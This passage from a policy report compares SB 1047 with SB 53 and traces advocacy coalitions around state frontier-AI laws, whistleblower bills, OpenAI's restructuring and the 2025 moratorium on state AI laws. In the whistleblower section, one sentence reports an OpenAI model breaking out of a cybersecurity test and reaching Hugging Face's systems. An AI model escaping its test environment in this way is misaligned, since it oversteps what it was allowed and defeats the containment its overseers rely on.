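| Developers covered | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Harm that matters | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
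| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Cloud customers | Know-your-customer rule | None |
| Employees who report risks | Protected, including contractors' staff | Protected, but not contractors |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
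| CalCompute | A consortium to plan it | A consortium to plan it |

The difference between the penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 grows with the cost of training the model. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have led to a $100 million penalty. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than a day.

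SB 53 also gives officials less discretion than its earlier drafts, which would have let the attorney general change who was covered. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Civil-liberties groups usually prefer such limits on official power, although companies wanted this one too.

Legislators cut several provisions late, including the compulsory audits from 2030 that Encode AI (2025) and its allies still described in an August 2025 letter. Independent audits had been one of the few remedies that both FLI and the civil-society groups at Bletchley Park requested in 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that the last amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also removed from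 public view companies' risk assessments of models used internally, so the state now receives only confidential summaries.

### Which groups changed position

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed 48 supporters of SB 53 in September 2025. Only 11 of them had been on the Assembly committee's list for SB 1047 in June 2024. All eight opponents of SB 53 were business groups.

| Organisation | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
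|---|---|---|
| Encode | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| CAIS Action Fund | Sponsor | Not listed |
| Secure AI Project | Not listed | Sponsor |
| FLI | Not listed; supported it in April | Support |
| EFF | Support if amended | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
| ACLU, EPIC, CDT | Not listed | Not listed |
| SEIU California | Support | Support |
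| California Federation of Labor Unions | Not listed | Support |
| TechEquity Action | Not listed | Support |
| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Support |

Oakland Privacy is the only civil-liberties group whose recorded position changed to support. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which has a background in rights and privacy and was founded by former EPIC head Marc Rotenberg, also joined. About a dozen of the other newcomers work on labour, children's safety or the accountability of technology companies. Roughly as many are AI safety organisations, and the rest include companies and public bodies such as the University of California. The coalition grew almost entirely by recruiting groups that had no listed position in 2024.

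The coalition kept growing after the legislature passed the bill. More than 20 organisations signed a letter that Encode AI (2025) published on 24 September, urging Newsom to sign it. They included ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Public Interest Privacy Center. The signatories compared AI with social media, which they said governments had let "run unregulated over our children for over a decade". Concern for children's safety thus led groups to support a bill about events that kill more than 50 people.

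The narrower text is the most obvious explanation for this growth, and it fits Oakland Privacy fairly well. Oakland Privacy already supported SB 53 in April 2025, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered it and the bill contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. It still supported the bill in September, after Wiener had added safety frameworks and incident reports, so the safety duties themselves were not what had kept it from supporting SB 1047. The SB 1047 provisions left out of SB 53, such as the know-your-customer rule and the shutdown requirement, are likelier reasons, though Oakland Privacy's 2024 objections do not appear in the analyses.

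The bill's text explains EFF's position less well. The April 2025 bill was close to the one EFF had asked for in 2024, and removing the parts it disliked was enough to avoid its opposition, but EFF was not among the supporters in September. The text also explains little about labour's position, because SEIU had supported the tougher bill and the state labour federation had not objected to it.

The change of sponsors probably mattered less. Two of the three sponsors stayed, and Calvin moved from the CAIS Action Fund to Encode, so some of the same people ran both campaigns. But the Secure AI Project wrote its main letter of support with technology equity groups, which may have brought in a few supporters.

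The experience of defeat seems more important, partly because it led to the narrower text. The letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies follows the working group's recommendations almost point by point, so a union or children's group could endorse a proposal from the governor's own experts without taking a view on human extinction. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). According to KQED, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53. In 2024 it had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

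The campaign against the federal moratorium on state AI laws may have helped as much as anything in the bill. Many of these groups had worked together on it in the summer of 2025, so by September they knew one another and had a reason to show that states could legislate.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The bill that Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got through the legislature in June 2025 would have banned releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Encode, the Secure AI Project and parents' groups supported it. In December, ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project organised a letter in which more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill without changes.

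Hochul signed it that month, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with wording from SB 53, dropped the ban on release, and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

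Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires outside audits of large frontier developers, a provision California had given up. It is the first state law to require them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly so. Latham & Watkins (2026) say that it largely follows the California and New York laws and that only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

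Under Illinois's law, disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, and large developers' safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three state laws together have created a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. California's law, in force since January 2026, is for now the only one of the three that companies must follow. Federal attempts to override such laws could still undo all of them.

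Pritzker explained his decision in terms either community could have used, saying that the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability" while ordinary people bore the consequences (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). It is unclear how much civil-liberties groups did for the Illinois bill. A measure that passes with almost no dissent is also a poor test of an alliance, because supporting it requires little of anyone.

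None of the three laws contains a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. Its absence removed the worst conflict between the two communities from state law, but there is little sign that catastrophic-risk groups dropped the rule to accommodate civil-liberties groups. The CAIS Action Fund, Encode and their allies kept it in SB 1047 despite EFF's objection, and it disappeared only after the governor vetoed the bill.

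### Whether the help went both ways

Labour, children's and technology equity groups significantly helped the catastrophic-risk side with SB 53. In return, they got some provisions in the bill, including CalCompute and whistleblower protection. That protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so it would exclude most of the people Gebru and colleagues had in mind in 2023, such as the contractors who label data.

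CalCompute was also a modest gain. It still depends on money from the legislature. SB 53 also lets the University of California accept private donations for it, an arrangement that both EFF and FLI had warned about.

Bills on present harms give a better test, because catastrophic-risk groups would have had to spend time on something outside their own programme. California's legislature considered several in the same two sessions:

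- **Algorithmic discrimination:** AB 2930 would have made companies check for bias in AI used for decisions such as hiring. It failed in August 2024.
- **Workplace surveillance and automation:** SB 7, which the state labour federation sponsored, would have stopped employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.
- **Police use of AI:** SB 524 requires police to disclose when AI has helped to write a report. EFF supported it, and Newsom signed it that October.

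CAIS, FLI and the Secure AI Project do not seem to have campaigned for any of the three. This is understandable for the Secure AI Project, which is small and works mainly on frontier developers. Even so, the exchange of support was uneven. The labour federation supported SB 53, and two weeks after signing it the governor vetoed the federation's own bill. Encode was the most likely of the catastrophic-risk groups to help, since it began by opposing biased risk scores used in courts, but by then its main state campaigns were about frontier models and children.

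Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. Companies that used such systems had to assess their effects, tell people when AI was involved and offer a way to appeal. The law had no computing threshold and did not address catastrophic risks.

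Industry fought the Act for two years, while labour and consumer groups defended it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 it replaced the Act with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. Again, the main catastrophic-risk groups do not seem to have made defending the Act a priority. Their campaign against the federal moratorium helped it indirectly, because the moratorium would have stopped Colorado from enforcing the Act. But they also had their own state bills to protect from the moratorium, so protecting Colorado's law took no extra effort.

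## Whistleblowers, OpenAI's restructuring and a California ballot measure

Campaigners have also used employment law and charity law against AI companies, and they can do this without agreeing on how safe a model must be. Most of these campaigns concerned OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

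Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

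On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that insiders are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not oversee them effectively. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name.

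They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding shares or other earned benefits
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed

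The signatories warned of risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction, covering the concerns of both communities. Their three endorsers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all came from the catastrophic-risk side. No civil-liberties group signed, although a contract that stops people from criticising a powerful company is an obvious free-expression issue.

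The signatories asked for voluntary promises, which a company could later abandon. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. Only legislators could extend the protection to people who reported those risks.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but the statute that allows this does not cover private companies. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* points out that nuclear and airline workers have their own protections, while AI workers do not. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct.

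Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The text of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees and contractors, including former ones, who report any of the following:

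- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI

The first of these matters most to people who work on present harms. The bill covers almost any employer that uses AI, so it would protect a bank employee who reported that the bank's lending software broke federal discrimination law. The second and third are closer to the concerns of the catastrophic-risk community. Privacy advocates would gain less. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an invasive product may be legal. It would also be hard to describe a loss of privacy as a danger to public health or safety.

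The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. This is a little stricter than the good-faith test Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The bill is still much broader than California's SB 53, which protects reports of dangers only if they could be catastrophic.

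An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. The remedies would include getting the job back and twice the lost pay. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The rules on proof may matter just as much. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. An outsider can't tell who is right. Grassley's bill uses the burdens of proof from the airline whistleblower law, under which an employee need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the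 person anyway.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who could fix the problem, but not reports to journalists. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add protection for public disclosure where other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. It also wants to forbid employers from discouraging reports, as a securities regulation already does, and to let courts step in before a case is over.

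### Who endorsed the bill, and what happened to it

According to the Office of Senator Coons (2025), the first endorsers were Encode, the Center for AI Policy, Americans for Responsible Innovation and three organisations that work on whistleblowing or fraud. The Center for AI Policy worked on catastrophic risk, and none of the six was a civil-liberties group.

That changed later in 2025, when 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee handling the bill. The Office of Senator Grassley lists CDT among the signatories, along with Encode and the Secure AI Project, so the letter counts as cooperation between the two communities. Demand Progress, the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, the National Employment Law Project and the National Consumers League also signed. The ACLU, EFF, EPIC, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did not. The signatories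 argued that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and mentioned harm to young people online as well as unsafe models.

The letter did not advance the bill. BillTrack50 lists a seventh sponsor, the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, but no action in the year after the Senate referred the bill to committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, giving the proposal a much better chance of a vote. It is unclear whether the amendment will survive negotiations over the final text.

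### Two campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by its nonprofit, to raise money from investors. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public mission. The nonprofit would have kept shares in the company but lost control of it.

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy Rob Bonta in California, where it operates, and Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated. Bonta's office was already investigating in January 2025, according to The Markup (2025).

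The larger campaign came from California charities and labour groups. On 9 April 2025 about 60 petitioners, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, asked Bonta to go to court to make OpenAI account for its charitable assets before it restructured, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they accused OpenAI of letting those assets "be diverted for private profit". They also feared that other start-ups might follow OpenAI's example, taking the tax advantages of a charity and then becoming ordinary companies once they had something to sell.

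Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, spoke of "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets" in the foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. This figure was too high, because investors had just valued the whole of OpenAI at about $300 billion, and they and the employees had claims to much of it. But even a fraction of that sum would create one of the largest charitable foundations in the world, so the petitioners had good reason to want a proper valuation.

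Two weeks later, a group of former OpenAI employees and outside experts wrote to both attorneys general, asking them to block the restructuring and protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. Goldman (2025) counts more than 30 signatories, nine of them former employees, while the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* reports ten former employees. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, told the AP, "I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created."

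The two campaigns relied on the same law but could have accepted different outcomes. OpenAI could in principle have settled the charities' complaint by paying a fair price, if the proceeds went to public purposes. Hedley's complaint could not be settled with money, because even a rich foundation could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model if it had no control over the company. Both groups opposed the original plan, so they did not have to choose between a fair price and control.

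OpenAI first conceded on control, saying on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge of the new company. Ten days later, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the charities' petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, after the company accepted conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It received about 26% of the company's shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys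 general of major changes.

On paper, these terms gave the former employees much of what they wanted. But almost the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves. The charities got a very large endowment, but no independent body runs it.

A critical commentary in Fortune (2026) says that no independent appraiser confirmed that the foundation received fair value, and that the foundation could sell all its shares and still control the board. That would reassure Hedley more than Blackwell. Bonta's approval depends on the foundation continuing to operate as a genuine charity, and in July 2026 his office was still investigating OpenAI.

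The charities and labour groups have continued their campaign as EyesOnOpenAI. In May 2026 they asked Bonta to reopen the settlement because of evidence from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Russell reports in the *Sacramento Bee* that they also asked for an investigation of OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, which they called evidence of "self-dealing".

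### The subpoenas

Musk's lawsuit also brought OpenAI into direct conflict with its nonprofit critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, FLI and the San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was backing them.

The question had some basis, since Musk had once been a major donor to FLI. But the subpoenas went well beyond funding. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home, and that it demanded private messages about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's claims.

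Civil-liberties groups have long regarded such demands as a threat to free association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court let the NAACP withhold its membership list from the state because exposure could frighten people away from joining. A company's subpoena in a private lawsuit raises a different legal question, but a small nonprofit that has to hand over its messages or pay lawyers to resist may feel similar pressure.

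The subpoenas gave the charities' campaign and the catastrophic-risk groups a shared grievance against OpenAI, but there is little evidence that they brought the organisations much closer. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI described itself as a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, and it was still campaigning mainly about charitable assets.

### The child-safety ballot measure

In California, campaigners who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had supported SB 53, planned a measure that would have banned some kinds of chatbot for children. OpenAI planned a rival measure that mostly repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Each included a clause under which the one with more votes would win.

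In January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the combined measure. AI companies would have to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, stop chatbots from simulating romance with children, and submit to independent safety audits. The measure would also ban advertising aimed at children. The state attorney general would enforce it.

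Other child-safety campaigners objected almost immediately. LAist reports that CITED and Tech Oversight California, which had sponsored earlier California AI laws, wrote to lawmakers criticising the measure. Critics said it would shield technology companies from accountability.

On 12 February Encode and the children's group Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. "We cannot have industry writing its own rules when it comes to protecting kids," they said in a joint statement published by Fairplay (2026). They promised to oppose any bill that copied the measure.

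OpenAI had not fully withdrawn the ballot measure, however, and in March EPIC joined a letter asking it to do so. EPIC (2026) objects that the protections for children were too narrow, that the measure would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules that govern them. The signatories pointed out that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. OpenAI had disclosed that more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts.

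Using a ballot measure made the second and third objections more serious. California's legislature generally can't change a law voters have passed unless the law allows it or voters approve, so a weak rule or a limit on lawsuits could last for years. CalMatters reported that the measure would go further and amend the state constitution, but Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* lists a requirement of 546,651 signatures, the number for an ordinary law.

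EPIC describes the other signatories as child-safety advocates, civil-society groups and technology policy organisations but does not name them, which is not enough to show that the letter united the two communities. Encode and EPIC still took the same position within about a month of each other, partly for the same reason.

The legislature then passed its own bill on the subject, Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT. The law makes chatbot companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harms such as encouraging self-harm, which partly meets EPIC's second objection. It also requires outside child-safety audits, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

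OpenAI still had a large part in writing the rules. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. OpenAI's lobbyist said the company was happy to support the result. The critics had moved the decision to the legislature, where elected officials could amend the text and other people could argue with OpenAI about it. This was a real gain, but a smaller one than keeping companies out.

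Adam's Law also requires age verification. Civil-liberties groups disagree about this requirement, and the ACLU and EPIC took different approaches to the Texas age-check case. None of EPIC's three objections to the ballot measure concerned age checks, so groups that disagreed about age verification could still oppose OpenAI together.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. They said the official reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also feared OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment. Dent's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026) reports that they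 warned in the letter that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues.

OpenAI said the three fired researchers had mishandled sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust", and denied that it had abandoned any safety commitment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both OpenAI's account and the researchers'. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but that talking to METR was his job. The public evidence does not settle whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule as an excuse to fire them.

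Grassley's bill might not have helped Korbak, because it would not protect a report to METR, which is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. The bill would apply if the researchers could show that OpenAI had fired them partly for warning their managers about a serious danger. "Right to Warn" went further in 2024, asking that employees be free to approach an independent organisation with relevant expertise, a description that fits METR well.

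No civil-liberties group or union seems to have publicly taken up the researchers' case, though it would have suited either because it involved disputes over both speech and dismissal. CDT and the National Employment Law Project had already endorsed a bill for workers in this position. Supporting a general rule is easier than defending particular people when the facts are in dispute, and it commits an organisation to much less.

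### Why this is easier to agree on than a regulator

People can support a whistleblower law without agreeing on which harms are worst. One employee may report biased hiring software and another may report a model that helps people make weapons, and the same procedure protects both. Such a law is a good example of the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommended. An AI regulator, by contrast, has to decide which harms to spend its staff and budget on.

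It also gives officials little new power. The Labor Department would decide whether a company had punished someone unlawfully but would have no say over which models the company could release. Nobody would have to identify cloud customers or monitor what users type. Civil-liberties groups have long defended people who expose secrets. ACLU lawyers advised Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. AI employees have their own reasons to want protection, and some have taken public risks for causes beyond their own jobs, such as joining a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

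Coalition members may disagree about public disclosure. People worried about government secrecy may want employees to be able to go to the press, while those worried about biological weapons may fear that a leaked safety report would teach someone how to make one. Grassley's bill avoids this conflict by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company, but under AIWI's proposal, supporters would have to decide how imminent a danger must be before an employee can publish.

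Agreement among advocates has not been enough to pass the whistleblower bill. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, but the whistleblower bill had support from both parties and still went a year without a committee vote. Even if it passes, an official who receives a warning will need the legal power to act on it. When the warning is about something dangerous but legal, a regulator would need a kind of authority over AI companies that the two communities find much harder to agree on.

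## The defeat of the federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. It threatened laws that mattered to both civil-liberties advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers. The two groups couldn't agree on a new regulator, but both campaigned against the moratorium to protect the powers that states already had.

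### What the moratorium would have blocked

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on 13 May as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. It covered laws on AI and on "automated decision systems", a term the bill defined so broadly that it could include an ordinary credit score. States could still pass such laws but not enforce them. The bill exempted laws that make AI easier to adopt and laws that treat AI like any other technology. Republicans also exempted criminal penalties before the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP.

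Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare companies from following different rules in each state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations counted more than 1,000 state and local AI bills that year. They argued that one state's rules affect customers everywhere, because companies prefer to sell the same product nationwide. This is a reasonable argument for national rules, but the moratorium did not contain any.

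Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill. Everything in such a bill must directly concern the budget, so on 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding.

By late June the condition applied only to states that accepted part of a new $500 million fund. The Senate Commerce Committee called the programme optional in its *ICYMI*. But Bullock (2025), in *The AI moratorium*, noted that a state that took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law could also lose its share of $42.45 billion in existing grants. On average, a state would have risked about $85 for every new dollar it accepted. Bullock expected rich states such as California and New York to refuse the money, while poorer and more rural states might give up regulating AI to get it. Axios' *Senate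 parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that on 27 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the budget rule, said the condition must not apply to the existing grants. Opponents still thought the final text left this unclear.

The moratorium threatened civil-rights laws such as Illinois HB 3773, which forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, or to use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race, and requires them to disclose when they use AI in employment decisions. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), judged that the moratorium would probably void the law. Illinois's general ban on job discrimination should have survived, but an employer might have argued that applying it to hiring software counted as regulating AI.

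For frontier AI, Haykel gave the example of New York's RAISE Act, which was still a bill at the time. Both the House and Senate versions of the moratorium would have blocked its safety requirements for developers.

Laws on government surveillance were harder to classify. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, listed a New Hampshire law that stops state agencies from using real-time biometric surveillance in public without a warrant. Haykel thought that law would survive because it governs the state's own conduct, not interstate commerce. Cantwell had a political reason to make the list long, but the moratorium's text was vague enough to support either reading.

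### Who campaigned, and with whom

Demand Progress and more than 140 other organisations wrote to House leaders on 19 May. Two days later, Encode and three children's and youth groups led a letter from 77 organisations, which said AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control", according to Common Sense Media (2025). The House passed the bill the next day. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then admitted that she had not known about the moratorium. She said she would have voted against the bill if she had, which alone would have reversed the result.

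State officials had the most obvious interest in keeping their powers. More than 260 state legislators from both parties wrote to Congress. Encode, ARI, Common Sense Media and two other groups organised the protest, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors asked Congress to remove the provision while supporting the rest of Trump's bill. Attorneys general from 37 states also objected.

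Civil-rights groups at first worked separately from the catastrophic-risk community. On 12 June the Leadership Conference and more than 50 other organisations asked senators to remove the moratorium. They warned that it could block state rules on the accuracy of police facial recognition, and pointed out that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. They did not mention catastrophic risks.

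The two communities came together in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, a letter that Demand Progress organised on 25 June. About 140 organisations signed it, including CDT, EPIC, the Brennan Center and Encode. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, also signed, two years after Gebru and her co-authors had accused the Future of Life Institute of fearmongering. The signatories listed harms ranging from biased health-care decisions to AI that helps people make biological weapons. They told senators that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the bill. This was the kind of incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas had proposed, and it was easy to reach because the signatories only had to oppose the moratorium.

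The table shows which efforts crossed the divide.

| Date in 2025 | Action | Civil-liberties groups involved | Catastrophic-risk groups involved | Grade of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Civil-rights letter to senators | ACLU, EFF, EPIC, CDT and others | None | Separate opposition |
| 25 June | Demand Progress letter to senators | CDT, EPIC, Brennan Center and others | Encode | Joint letter |
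| 27 June | Child-safety letter to leaders of Congress | Oakland Privacy | Encode | Joint letter |
| 30 June | Letter against the Blackburn–Cruz compromise | Access Now, Oakland Privacy | Encode, FLI | Joint letter |
| 30 June | Statement by EFF | EFF | None | Separate opposition |

Among the groups focused on catastrophic risk, Encode did most of the work opposing the moratorium. The ACLU and EFF, two of the best-known civil-liberties groups, signed none of the joint letters in the table.

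### From the compromise to the 99–1 vote

The moratorium nearly survived. On 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had been one of the moratorium's main critics. The compromise shortened it to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on imitations of artists, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers' voices. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that Blackburn agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

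The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The burden of a law against AI imitations of singers falls almost entirely on AI, so a company could have argued that such a law failed the test. LawAI, the research institute where Bullock works, circulated an analysis that night suggesting that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

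More than 130 organisations made much the same argument in a letter that day. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes the letter alongside separate objections from EFF, a dockworkers' union and others. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the child-safety language without consulting the group.

Meanwhile, two Trump allies, the podcaster Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis, urged Bannon's audience to call their senators. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Bannon also promised Blackburn his audience's support if she abandoned the deal, while Davis pressed the White House to stay out of the fight. Blackburn withdrew from the deal at about 8 p.m. An hour later, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium.

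Republicans had 53 of the 100 Senate seats. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the moratorium, so Blackburn's change of mind left the Senate split 50–50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine then backed Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium, giving it a majority. Trump made no public statement that night. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium.

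The final vote greatly overstates how many senators had wanted to defeat the moratorium. The real division was closer to 51–49. Once the amendment to remove the moratorium had 51 likely supporters, a Republican who voted against it would have annoyed governors and constituents without saving the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for the amendment, after saying that his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier.

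Not all of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium wanted to leave AI regulation to the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office quotes her as saying that Congress could not block state laws "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. She might therefore accept preemption if it came with federal rules.

### How much the advocates mattered

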